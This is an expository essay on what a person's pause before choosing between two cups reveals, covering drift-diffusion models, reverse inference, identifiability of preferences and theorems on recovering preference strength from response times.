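# What a pause reveals: telling apart unsettled goals, uncertainty about the world, difficulty of movement and weak preference

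## What a pause is and what can cause it

A pause is an interval in which an expected choice or movement is delayed, stops or slows markedly. Psychologists have long timed people's choices to learn about the processes behind them, and more recently researchers have used these timings to estimate how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Engineers who build robots to work beside people care about pauses because the robot must do something when the person next to it stops. All of them face the problem that very different causes produce pauses that look alike to an observer. This problem is most serious when someone treats hesitation as evidence about values, reasoning that a person who hesitates between two things must like them about equally.

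### One reach, four explanations

Late in the evening, two lidded cups stand on a kitchen table, coffee on the left and camomile tea on the right, each with a small label. A person reaches towards them, stops with their hand in the air for two seconds, then takes the left one. A helper, perhaps a relative or a care robot, is watching.

The person may not have decided what they want from the evening. They want to finish some work, which coffee would help with, but they also want to sleep well, which camomile would help with. This is goal ambiguity, where the person has not settled which goal to pursue or how to weight their goals. A helper who slides either cup forward is deciding for them. It would be better to wait, or to ask what they want to do this evening rather than which drink they want.

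Suppose instead that the person has wanted coffee for an hour but cannot read the labels from where they stand. This is perceptual uncertainty, because they do not know a relevant fact about the scene, which cup is which. The helper can end the pause by reading the labels aloud. If the helper asked what they would like tonight, they would answer quickly but still not know which cup to take.

A pause can also come from difficulty with the movement. The person has planning difficulty if they know exactly which cup they want and where it is, but need time to work out how to reach past a tall glass without knocking it over. If the way is clear but their hand is stiff, the delay is execution time, the time a person spends preparing and performing the movement after making the choice. The helper should move the glass in the first case and bring the cup closer in the second. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*,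 Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) make a corresponding distinction for machines, since a robot can be physically capable of an action and still be unsure about an object or an observation.

Finally, the person may have only a weak preference. They can read the labels and reach either cup, but they like both drinks almost equally. The helper can do nothing or hand over the nearer cup, because the person loses almost nothing by getting the drink they like slightly less. Asking would be more trouble than a wrong guess.

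Weak preference and goal ambiguity are easy to confuse, and an example with invented numbers shows how the mistake can do harm. Suppose coffee is worth 10 to a person if the evening is for work and 2 if it is for sleep, while camomile is worth 2 for work and 10 for sleep. If the person gives the two goals equal weight, each drink averages 6, the same as for an indifferent person who values both at 6. The indifferent person loses nothing with either cup, but the undecided person loses 8 if the drink doesn't suit the goal they eventually settle on. A helper who reads the pause as indifference and picks a cup at random will cause the undecided person that loss half the time.

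What the helper may remember also depends on the cause of the pause. If the helper notes "prefers coffee, but only just", the note is right for weak preference but wrong for the unreadable label, the tall glass and the stiff hand, where the person may want coffee very much. The same issue arises on a larger scale when developers train AI systems on human judgements. Reward models are programs that learn from people's comparisons how to score an AI system's output. *ResponseRank* (2025), a work on these models, takes response times as a signal of how strong each preference was. A judge who answered slowly because the text was hard to read would then count as having a weak preference.

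Correctly identifying the cause of a pause doesn't by itself justify helping immediately. Some people interviewed for *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) worried that a robot's active assistance would feel intrusive or come too quickly.

### Mixed causes, and causes outside the four

A pause can have more than one cause. A person with stiff hands may also have trouble reading small print, and someone who likes both drinks equally may still need to get past the glass. Either each cause adds part of the two seconds, or two causes overlap and together take little longer than one.

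A pause can also have causes other than these four. The person may have been distracted by a noise in the next room. They may be cautious, wanting to be surer than usual before they commit because the coffee is hot and a spill would be unpleasant. If the helper's own hand is moving towards the coffee, the person may stop out of politeness to let the helper go first, and that pause is hardly any evidence of whether they want the coffee. *Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026) notes that people hesitate to negotiate right-of-way and to soften commitments as well as to communicate uncertainty, and that observers read the same pause in a robot as caution or deference in one setting and as a malfunction in another.

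Caution is easy to mistake for lack of ability. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two imaginary men, aged 73 and 22, who press buttons to classify strings of letters as words or non-words. The younger man is much quicker, and the older man is slightly more accurate. The older man may be worse at recognising words, more careful before answering, or slower to press a button, but you can't tell which from their average speed and accuracy.

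### The drift-diffusion model

Researchers who want to separate such components usually start from the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option over another accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the process to a tug-of-war. The model keeps a single running total, x, of the evidence for the left cup minus the evidence for the right cup. The total starts at zero and changes according to

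dx = μ dt + σ dW

Here dt is a very short time and μ is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence accumulates. W is a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the noise. The person chooses the left cup when x reaches +θ and the right cup when it reaches −θ.

In a simulation with a drift rate of 0.5 per second, noise of 1 and steps of 0.01 seconds, the total moves 0.005 towards the left cup at every step, plus a random amount, typically about 0.1, in either direction. The noise is typically 20 times larger than the drift on a single step, but drift grows in proportion to time, while noise grows only with the square root of time. Without a threshold to stop the process, drift would add 0.5 after one second, against typical noise of 1, and both would reach 2 after four seconds. A high threshold therefore makes choices slower and more consistent,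 because drift has time to outweigh the noise. With a low threshold, the person answers fast and the choice depends on noise more often.

The observed response time, counted from the moment the choice is offered to the response, is longer than this process:

response time = decision time + t0

The last term is non-decision time, t0, which a person spends taking in the stimulus and moving. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the same sum and notes that an analyst can allow for t0 if it is fixed, but if it varies at random or from person to person, the analyst has to estimate it together with the threshold and the drift rate, possibly from one observation per person.

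For choices by value, the link to preference comes through the drift rate. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences*, follow earlier work in setting

μ = β(ua − ub)

where ua and ub are the utilities of the left and right cup, that is, how much each is worth to the person, and β is the person's sensitivity to a difference in utility. When the drinks are worth nearly the same, μ is close to zero and the decision tends to be slow. It still ends, because noise alone eventually carries the total to one threshold or the other, and at a drift rate of exactly zero each cup wins half the time.

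This equation is the only basis for interpreting hesitation as weak preference, but the utility difference is just one of several quantities in the model that can lengthen a response.

| Quantity | What it stands for | What would lengthen the response over the cups |
|---|---|---|
| ua − ub | Difference in utility | The person likes both drinks almost equally |
| β | Sensitivity to that difference | The labels are hard to read, or attention is elsewhere |
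| θ | Threshold, read as caution | The person wants to be surer than usual before committing |
| t0 | Non-decision time | The hand is stiff, or the glass is in the way |

Where the table places each cause is partly a matter of convention. Krajbich describes the drift rate as reflecting both the decision-maker's ability and how distinguishable the options are, so an unreadable label can reasonably appear as low sensitivity. But the time the person spends leaning forward to read the label is part of taking in the stimulus, so it goes into t0. Planning a route round the glass has no term of its own, so it also goes into t0, which includes everything except comparing the drinks.

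Goal ambiguity fits the basic model worst. Once the weights are settled, ua and ub are fixed, and so is the drift rate. But if a person is still wavering between work and sleep, the drift rate favours the coffee at one moment and the camomile at the next. In the basic model these two tendencies average out, so the person looks indifferent. Richer versions let the weights on different attributes change during the decision.

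Other extensions of the model also apply to this scene. The total may start closer to one threshold, which would represent a habit of taking the left cup. The threshold may also fall as time passes, which *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common way of representing urgency. That paper is about traffic, where the response is often a series of adjustments to braking or steering rather than a single choice. The kitchen scene is somewhat similar, because the hand over the table was already moving when it stopped, whereas in the standard model a person decides and then moves.

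### From the pause back to the cause

The model predicts delays from their causes, but the helper has to infer the cause from the delay. Reasoning from an observed effect to one of its several possible causes is called reverse inference. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined its use in brain imaging, where researchers inferred a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. The argument is deductively invalid. Weak preference makes people slow, but it does not follow that a person who was slow had a weak preference. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, raise the same objection to conclusions drawn from response times, because several processes contribute to any delay.

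An invalid deduction can still be useful evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(cause | pause) = P(pause | cause) × P(cause) / P(pause)

The left-hand side is the probability of the cause once the helper has seen the pause. P(cause) is its probability beforehand, and P(pause) is the overall probability of such a pause from any cause. Suppose the helper thinks, before the reach, that there is a 30% chance that the person's preference is weak, and that a weak preference would produce a pause like this one 60% of the time. What follows depends on how often the person would pause anyway. If people with a clear preference pause like this only 5% of the time, the probability of weak preference rises from 30% to 84%. If dim light and a crowded table make them pause 30% of the time, it rises to 46%. And if they pause 60% of the time, it stays at 30%, and the helper has learned nothing about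 the person's preference. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic is not.)

An effect is good evidence for a cause to the extent that other causes seldom produce it. Poldrack calls this selectivity. Using a database of published brain-imaging comparisons, he found that activity in Broca's area, a region associated with speech, would raise the probability that a person is using language from 50% to only 69%, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. He notes that inferences from behaviour have the same limits.

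Applying Bayes' rule to the full range of causes requires a list of explanations that exclude one another and leave nothing out. Because several causes can be present in the same pause, the list must contain every combination of them. Four causes, each present or absent, give sixteen combinations, and adding distraction, caution and courtesy gives 128. In practice researchers simplify. In their basic model, Gates and colleagues hold β and θ fixed, leave out t0, and apply the rule to the utilities alone. This gives a clear answer, but only by ruling out the rival causes beforehand. With nothing else free to vary, a longer delay can only mean a smaller difference in utility. Inverse planning applies the rule to actions, by asking which goals or beliefs would make a planner act as observed. In the Bayesian form that *AutoToM* (2025) describes, an observer who assumes that the agent acts rationally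 can infer its beliefs as well as its goals, so the approach can account for a person who wants coffee and does not know which cup holds it.

More data can pin down a quantity only if it is identifiable, meaning that two different values of it can never produce the same distribution of observations. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, puts the question of identifiability before any question of estimation. In the drift-diffusion model, doubling μ, σ and θ together leaves every choice and response time unchanged, because the unit of evidence is arbitrary, so researchers fix one of the three, usually the noise. The equation for the drift rate has another identification problem, which is more serious for anyone interested in values. Only the product of β and the utility difference affects behaviour, so a person who cares a great deal about the difference but has low sensitivity to it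 can behave exactly like one who cares little and has high sensitivity.

Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data arose. The helper in the kitchen has only one two-second observation, but even with unlimited observations, the helper's ability to tell weak preference from caution or a stiff hand would depend on what they were willing to assume about the person.

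## Why the length of a pause cannot identify its cause

An observer can't infer the cause of a pause from a person's average response time, even if they know it exactly, because several different changes in the drift-diffusion model can produce the same average. Knowing which option the person takes and how much their response times vary helps distinguish some of the causes, but not all of them. Two more general mathematical results, one about models of this kind and one about inferring preferences from any behaviour, show how much of the explanation of a pause has to come from assumptions.

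### The average response time

When the running total starts at zero and the thresholds stay fixed at +θ and −θ, the model has simple formulas for speed and accuracy, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, set out in equivalent form:

mean response time = t0 + (θ/μ) tanh(θμ/σ²)

probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θμ/σ²))

The better option is the one with the higher utility for the person, and a positive μ favours that option. For positive x, tanh(x) is nearly equal to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large.

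The formula for mean response time follows from the formula for accuracy. If the person chooses the better option with probability P, the running total ends at +θ in a fraction P of decisions and at −θ in the rest. Its average final value is therefore θ(2P − 1), which equals θ tanh(θμ/σ²). Because the noise averages to zero, this value must equal the drift rate, μ per second, multiplied by the mean decision time. Dividing it by μ gives the mean decision time, and adding t0 gives the mean response time.

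At high drift rates, the mean decision time is close to θ/μ, which is distance divided by speed. As the drift rate falls towards zero, the mean decision time approaches θ²/σ², the time noise alone takes to reach a threshold.

### Five causes of the same delay

Suppose a person prefers coffee to camomile by 2 units of utility. Their sensitivity β is 1, so the drift rate μ is 2 per second. The noise σ is 1, the threshold θ is 1.25 and the non-decision time is 0.4 seconds. Then θμ/σ² is 2.5, and the average decision time is (θ/μ) tanh(2.5) = 0.625 × 0.987 = 0.62 seconds. Adding the non-decision time gives an average response time of 1.02 seconds. The person chooses coffee 99.3% of the time.

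Each of the following changes alone raises the mean response time to about 1.93 seconds. The inputs are invented, and the results follow from the model.

| Cause of delay | What changes | Mean response time | Standard deviation | Chooses coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Nothing | 1.02 s | 0.38 s | 99.3% |
| Weak preference | Utility difference falls from 2 to 0.2 | 1.93 s | 1.24 s | 62% |
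| Poor view | Sensitivity β falls from 1 to 0.1 | 1.93 s | 1.24 s | 62% |
| Goal ambiguity | Drift switches rapidly between +2 and −2 | about 1.93 s | about 1.24 s | about 62% |
| Caution | Threshold θ rises from 1.25 to 3.06 | 1.93 s | 0.62 s | over 99.99% |
| Slow execution | Non-decision time t0 rises from 0.4 s to 1.31 s | 1.93 s | 0.38 s | 99.3% |

With a weak preference, the drift rate is 0.2, so θμ/σ² is only 0.25 and tanh(0.25) is 0.245. The ratio θ/μ rises to 6.25 seconds, and multiplying the two gives a decision time of 1.53 seconds. A cautious person also takes 1.53 seconds to decide, because their evidence builds up at the baseline rate but has further to go. When the hand is stiff, the decision still takes 0.62 seconds, and t0, the time spent on everything else, is 1.31 seconds. A tall glass that adds 0.91 seconds of planning would have the same effect on t0 as the stiff hand,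 so planning difficulty and slow execution are indistinguishable in the model.

A longer pause does not always point to a weaker preference, even in a model that links the two. For the person in the example, a complete lack of preference would give a mean response time of 1.96 seconds, hardly more than the 1.93 seconds for a utility difference of 0.2. If the average were 3 seconds, weak preference alone could not explain it, and the observer would have to suppose that the person had also become more cautious or slower to move. (A single response can of course take much longer than the average.)

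The figures for goal ambiguity are an approximation based on average drift. They assume that the person thinks about work 55% of the time, when coffee is better by 2, and about sleep 45% of the time, when camomile is better by 2, so the average drift is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.2. Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993, treats this kind of wavering as part of the decision process, and Krajbich names it as the first model to extend drift-diffusion to preferences. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how fast the person switches goals. If they switch at random moments, about ten times a second in each direction, the switching adds noise and lowers the mean time to roughly 1.7 seconds. If they settle on one goal each evening before they reach for a drink, they take only 1.02 seconds and choose coffee on about 55% of evenings. An unsettled goal can therefore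 produce inconsistent choices without a pause.

Bogacz and colleagues describe a version of the model, also from Busemeyer and Townsend, in which the accumulated evidence can fade. When it does, later moments of wavering influence the choice more than earlier ones, so a person who happened to be thinking about work just before reaching would be more likely to take the coffee than the 55% figure suggests.

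### What repeated choices can separate

The person who is cautious or has a stiff hand nearly always takes the coffee, while the person with a weak preference, a poor view or a rapidly changing goal takes it only 62% of the time. Suppose the helper watches the same choice on ten evenings, and each choice is independent of the others. The probability of taking the same drink all ten times is more than 93% for a person with a stiff hand and under 1% for a person with a weak preference. Ten identical choices are therefore strong evidence against weak preference, however long the person paused.

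Watching a single evening is much less useful, because the causes differ in how consistently the person chooses the same drink, and one choice can't show consistency. A helper who has no idea beforehand which drink the person likes better learns nothing about the cause of the pause from seeing them take the coffee. Someone who strongly prefers coffee would probably take it, but someone who strongly prefers camomile probably wouldn't, and the helper doesn't know which of them they are watching.

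Caution and slow execution both go with consistent choices, so to tell them apart the helper would have to look at how the response times vary. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that, in the standard model, non-decision time shifts the whole distribution of decision times. With a stiff hand, every response takes 0.91 seconds longer than at baseline, and none can come before 1.31 seconds. Caution stretches the distribution instead, so about one response in eight would still come before 1.31 seconds, and others would take much longer than the average. This test works well only if the stiffness adds the same delay every evening. If the hand is worse on some evenings, slow execution will also produce a wide spread.

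Experimenters can make the same mistake as the helper. Bogacz and colleagues point out that a change meant to make a task harder could instead lead participants to raise their thresholds, which also changes response times. An experimenter who looked only at the times would then conclude that the task had become harder, when participants had just become more careful.

### Weak preference and poor view

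A helper cannot distinguish the person with the weak preference from the person with the poor view by watching them, however long the helper watches. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the utility difference, which is 0.2 for both people (1 × 0.2 for the weak preference and 0.1 × 2 for the poor view). They therefore have the same probability of choosing each cup and the same distribution of response times. Data from a thousand evenings would give an excellent estimate of the product but could not determine either factor.

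Without help, each person takes the worse cup 38% of the time, but one loses much more by it. The person with the weak preference loses 0.2 units of utility each time, or about 0.08 per evening on average. The person who can't read the labels loses 2 units each time, or about 0.76 per evening. Reading the labels aloud would prevent nearly all of the second loss but almost none of the first. A helper who treats both pauses as indifference won't read the labels aloud, even to the person who would benefit most.

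Researchers who estimate preferences from response times avoid the problem by fixing β or assuming it stays the same across the choices they compare. Gates and colleagues, who fix both β and the threshold, report that their model's main qualitative predictions hold over a reasonable range of values of both. This gives some support to the idea that, at any given sensitivity and threshold, a faster choice suggests a stronger preference. But it does not justify comparing two people, or a bright evening with a dim one, when sensitivity may also differ. Under stronger assumptions about what stays constant, theorists have proved that choices and response times can reveal the relative strength of preferences.

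Low sensitivity is also only one way to represent a poor view. Dim light might instead make the evidence noisier without changing the average drift. If σ rose from 1 to 3 with everything else at baseline, the person would choose coffee only 64% of the time but would respond in 0.57 seconds on average, much faster than before. The extra noise would carry the running total to a threshold sooner. People who can't read a label usually slow down. To explain this slowing with extra noise, the modeller would also have to assume that the person notices the difficulty and raises their threshold.

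### Variation from one choice to the next

So far the model has used the same drift rate for every choice. A well-known fault of this version is that it predicts mistaken choices take exactly as long as correct ones, whereas in many experiments mistakes are slower. In 1978 Ratcliff addressed this by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial according to a normal distribution (a bell curve). Most mistakes then come from trials with a low drift rate, which are slow. Later versions also let the starting point vary, which produces fast mistakes on trials that begin close to the wrong threshold.

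The model's predictions depend heavily on the assumption that variation between trials follows a bell curve. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that if this variation can take any form, the model can exactly match any possible pattern of choices and response times. They proved the same for the linear ballistic accumulator, a related model in which the evidence for each option grows in a straight line and the first to reach its threshold wins. Since a model that can match any pattern rules out none, on their account the predictions of these models come from the assumed distributions and not from the idea that evidence accumulates to a threshold.

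In a simplified case with no noise within each choice, the running total climbs in a straight line, and the decision time is the threshold divided by that evening's drift rate. A response of 1.93 seconds, of which 0.4 is non-decision time, fits a threshold of 1.25 if the drift rate was about 0.82, or a threshold of 3.06 if it was 2. The modeller can do the same for every response, using negative drift rates for the evenings when the person took camomile. Any data can therefore be fitted perfectly at either threshold by choosing a suitable distribution of drift rates, so the modeller can describe the person as indecisive or cautious without making the fit worse.

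In the second part of the same paper, Jones and Dzhafarov translate both models into a framework due to Grice, in which evidence grows in a completely predictable way and the threshold is random. In this framework, a slow evening is one on which the person happened to need more evidence before moving. The framework can also reproduce any data.

Experimenters often try to limit this freedom by assuming selective influence, which means that an experimental change alters only one component of the process. Jones and Dzhafarov found that only one such assumption restricts the general models, namely that telling people to be fast or accurate leaves the growth of evidence unchanged. They consider this assumption theoretically questionable, and experimental results on it are mixed. *Vision for the blind* lists several studies in which instructions to hurry lowered the estimated drift rate.

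Two groups of researchers objected. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon replied that the all-purpose model is hardly a diffusion model any more. In the model that psychologists actually use, most of the variation in response times comes from moment-to-moment noise within each decision, but the proof lets that noise shrink towards zero, as in the simplified case above. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) objects more bluntly that an infinitely flexible model of course fits everything, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century of work. It also rejects the conclusion that existing models owe their success to their distributional assumptions. Jones and Dzhafarov answered both groups in *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models*.

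The objections are right about the models in use. A drift-diffusion model with normally distributed drift rates makes predictions that data can contradict, and the 2014 theorem does not show otherwise. *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints* (Jones, 2021) examines how much restriction is enough to make such models testable. Jones kept the disputed assumption about speed instructions, set a lower limit on the noise, and allowed only distributions of drift rates with a single peak. He then asked whether the models still needed variation in the starting point, which many researchers had regarded as essential for fitting data. He proved that the linear ballistic accumulator can make exactly the same predictions without it, and that the diffusion model can do so in the limit of negligible noise. In simulations based on real data, a diffusion model without starting-point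 variation could closely mimic the standard one even with noise at its usual strength.

If the person in the kitchen takes the coffee unusually quickly one evening, they may have started closer to that threshold out of habit, or the coffee may have appealed more than usual once they considered it. Only the second explanation would normally count as evidence of a stronger preference. Jones's result means that even a fairly well-behaved model can fail to distinguish the two.

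Another response to the criticism is to measure the variation instead of assuming it. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, used data from 132 people who each spent 20 sessions judging whether they had seen particular words before. People took 253 milliseconds longer on average when they failed to recognise a studied word than when they recognised one. The researchers predicted the drift rate on each trial from properties of the word, whether the person had already recalled it, and electrical activity recorded at the scalp. If the random variation in the model stands for real differences like these, it should shrink when the measured ones are added. It did in their simulations, but it barely shrank in the real data, even though the measurements accounted for a large amount of variation in drift. They conclude that something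 other than variation in drift must be producing the slow errors in these data. One of several candidates is thresholds that move closer together as a decision goes on. A model component can therefore fit response times well for decades without representing the process it is named after.

None of this work helps distinguish weak preference from a poor view. Even if the critics of Jones and Dzhafarov are right on every point, and the distributions, the noise and the effects of instructions are all exactly as the standard model assumes, the data would identify the average drift rate but not how much of it was due to sensitivity and how much to utility. The 2014 theorem is about which patterns of data a model can fit, and it does not imply that every pause is equally compatible with every preference once the analyst has accepted a particular model.

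### Preferences and the way people act on them

A more general result does concern preferences directly, and it does not depend on a drift-diffusion model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour. These methods usually assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. But people forget things, hold false beliefs and make the same mistakes repeatedly. To interpret their behaviour, an observer has to infer both what they want and how they turn wants into actions.

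Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner includes all the person's skills, limitations and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Unlike the helper in the kitchen, the observer in this setting knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

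Knowing an agent's policy does not limit what its reward function could be. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy.

This result also applies to pauses, because a pause is part of the policy. The state of the kitchen can include how long the hand has been in the air, and at each moment the person can move left, move right or keep still. The observed policy is to keep still for two seconds and then take the coffee. The person may want coffee and take two seconds to read the labels. They may want nothing and be carrying out a fixed routine. They may always do whatever is most rewarding at that instant, and find it rewarding to stand with one hand out for exactly two seconds and then pick up the cup on the left. Or they may always do whatever is least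 rewarding, and dislike both keeping still and taking the coffee. Each of these explanations predicts the same behaviour, in this kitchen and everywhere else.

Such ignorance would limit how well an assistant could help. Its regret is the difference between the best outcome available and the outcome obtained, both measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, note that whatever policy an ignorant assistant follows, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. An assistant that always hands over the coffee risks the maximum regret of 2, and one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink the person wanted.

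An observer who prefers simpler explanations still has little reason to reject these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The silly pairs are barely more complex than the policy. To write down the fixed routine, for example, a programmer needs only the policy and a few extra lines saying that the reward is always zero.

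A realistic explanation is much more complex, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, which seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would need to include details like that, so a preference for simplicity tends to favour the silly explanations over the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, or that limit the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone, and find that these don't solve the problem.

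The claim that realistic explanations are complex is less secure than the theorem. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. The claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. One is that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational.

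Another case does not depend on that conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any realistic reward function, and also reverse the planner so that it treats good as bad, the behaviour stays the same and the complexity stays almost the same. The drift rate equation gives a simple example. A sensitivity of 1 and a utility difference of 2 in favour of coffee give a drift rate of 2, and so do a sensitivity of −1 and a utility difference of 2 in favour of camomile. The second person reliably picks coffee, the drink they like less, with the same pauses as the first. Everyone who uses the model assumes that the sensitivity, β, is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer. This assumption is reasonable, but no record of choices and response times could establish it.

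Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions, since they concern what someone is likely to value and what counts as acting reasonably. People must share many of them, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows any planner. The drift-diffusion model allows only a narrow family of planners, and within that family a person who takes the coffee 99% of the time does prefer coffee. Pauses can therefore be informative about preference given such assumptions, but longer records of pauses cannot replace the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

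They also consider whether looking inside the person would help an observer. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. These aims are opposite, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided that the names in the code meant what they appeared to mean, but a human brain has no named parts to read in this way. In practice an observer would watch what Alice did when she already knew Bob's hand,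 much as the helper could read the labels aloud and see which cup the person took. Both tests assume that people who know the facts will act on what they want.

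## Recovering strength of preference from choices and response times

Economists and computer scientists have proved that response times can reveal facts about preferences that choices alone cannot. Their methods need fewer assumptions about the randomness in people's choices, but they all assume something about why people are slow to choose.

### The chronometric function

Suppose a person chooses coffee on 60 evenings out of 100 and camomile on the other 40. Their tastes may vary from evening to evening. If coffee is worth 0.5 more to them on its 60 evenings and camomile is worth 2 more on its 40, then coffee's value minus camomile's averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5. Camomile is therefore worth more to them on average, even though they choose it less often.

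Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) address this problem in *Time Will Tell* with a random utility model, in which the value of each option varies around a fixed average and the person takes whichever option is worth more at that moment. They define the preferred option as the one with the higher average. Specialists already knew that choice frequencies can't identify that option unless the analyst assumes something about the shape of the variation. Analysts often assume that it is symmetric, which rules out cases like the one above, but this assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20, and their attitude to risk varies evenly over a range. The person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, even though the gamble has the higher average utility.

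Response times can supply the missing information through the chronometric function, which gives the response time for each size of utility difference. The larger the difference, the faster the choice. Psychologists have found this pattern in judgements of which of two numbers is larger, and Dashiell found it in choices between colours in 1937. In symbols,

response time = r(|v|)

where v is the utility difference at the moment of choice and r is a decreasing function that grows without limit as v approaches zero. The analyst doesn't need to know its exact shape. If r(v) happened to be 1/v, the person above would take 2 seconds on each coffee evening and half a second on each camomile evening. The speed of the camomile choices would be a sign that the majority of choices might be misleading.

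### When choices and times reveal a preference

Let p be the probability that the person takes coffee. Let F_coffee(t) be the proportion of their coffee choices that they make within time t, and define F_camomile(t) in the same way. The main theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is that coffee has at least as high an average utility as camomile if

F_camomile(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × F_coffee(t) for every t ≥ 0

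Whatever deadline the analyst picks, the person must be at least as likely to have taken coffee by then as camomile. If coffee is also strictly more likely by some deadline, its average utility is strictly higher.

Two invented people, Ana and Ben, both take coffee on 60 evenings out of 100.

| Time limit | Ana: coffee | Ana: camomile | Ben: coffee | Ben: camomile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
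| 2 seconds | 45 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 seconds | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

For Ana, coffee is ahead at every deadline in the table. At one second, F_camomile is 10/40 = 0.25, and the right-hand side is 1.5 × 20/60 = 0.5. If the same holds at the deadlines in between, Ana prefers coffee. For Ben, camomile is ahead at one and two seconds and coffee at three, so the condition holds in neither direction and the analyst should draw no conclusion. An analyst who assumed symmetry would have concluded that Ben prefers coffee.

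The proof relies on the fact that a response within time t means the utility difference was larger than some fixed amount s. A short deadline corresponds to a large s. If coffee is ahead at every deadline, then for every s, evenings when coffee was better by more than s are at least as common as evenings when camomile was better by more than s. The average difference in favour of coffee is

∫ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity

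and it can't be negative, because the bracket never is.

The condition is less demanding than it looks. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it always identifies the preferred option when the variation in utility is symmetric. It also does so for data from a drift-diffusion model with fixed or falling thresholds, provided the drift favours the option with the higher utility. They also prove that their model can fit any pattern of choices and response times between two options, so data on coffee and camomile alone could never show that the chronometric assumption was wrong for this person. With more options, the assumption can be tested because the preferences it implies might form a cycle.

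### Which noise the theorem tolerates

Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow for this by multiplying each time by a random factor that averages 1 and whose distribution doesn't depend on the utility difference. If the variation in utility is symmetric and has no upper or lower limit, the condition still gives the right answer. The same reasoning applies to a stiff hand that adds the same delay, or random delays from the same distribution, to reaches for either option.

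A delay that depends on which cup the person takes can produce a false result. Suppose a tall glass in front of the camomile adds two seconds every time Ben takes it. He now takes no camomile within the first two seconds, and within three he has taken camomile 25 times and coffee 60 times. Coffee is ahead at every deadline, so the theorem would imply a preference for coffee that his original data did not show.

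The theorem gives the direction of a preference but not its strength. This makes it robust to some of the other causes of delay. In the drift-diffusion model, caution or a poor view doesn't change the sign of a person's drift rate, so the condition still holds for the drink they prefer.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues again assume symmetry to compare strengths of preference. Suppose the helper has never seen the person choose between coffee and camomile, but has seen them choose coffee over water 80% of the time and camomile over water 75% of the time. For each drink, the helper should find the response time at the percentile given by (1 − p)/p, where p is how often the person chooses that drink over water. This is 0.2/0.8, the 25th percentile, for coffee and 0.25/0.75, the 33rd, for camomile. If these times are 0.8 and 1.1 seconds, the person prefers coffee to camomile. Under symmetry, each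 time equals r at twice the drink's average utility difference from water, so a shorter time means a larger difference, a property that mean and median times lack.

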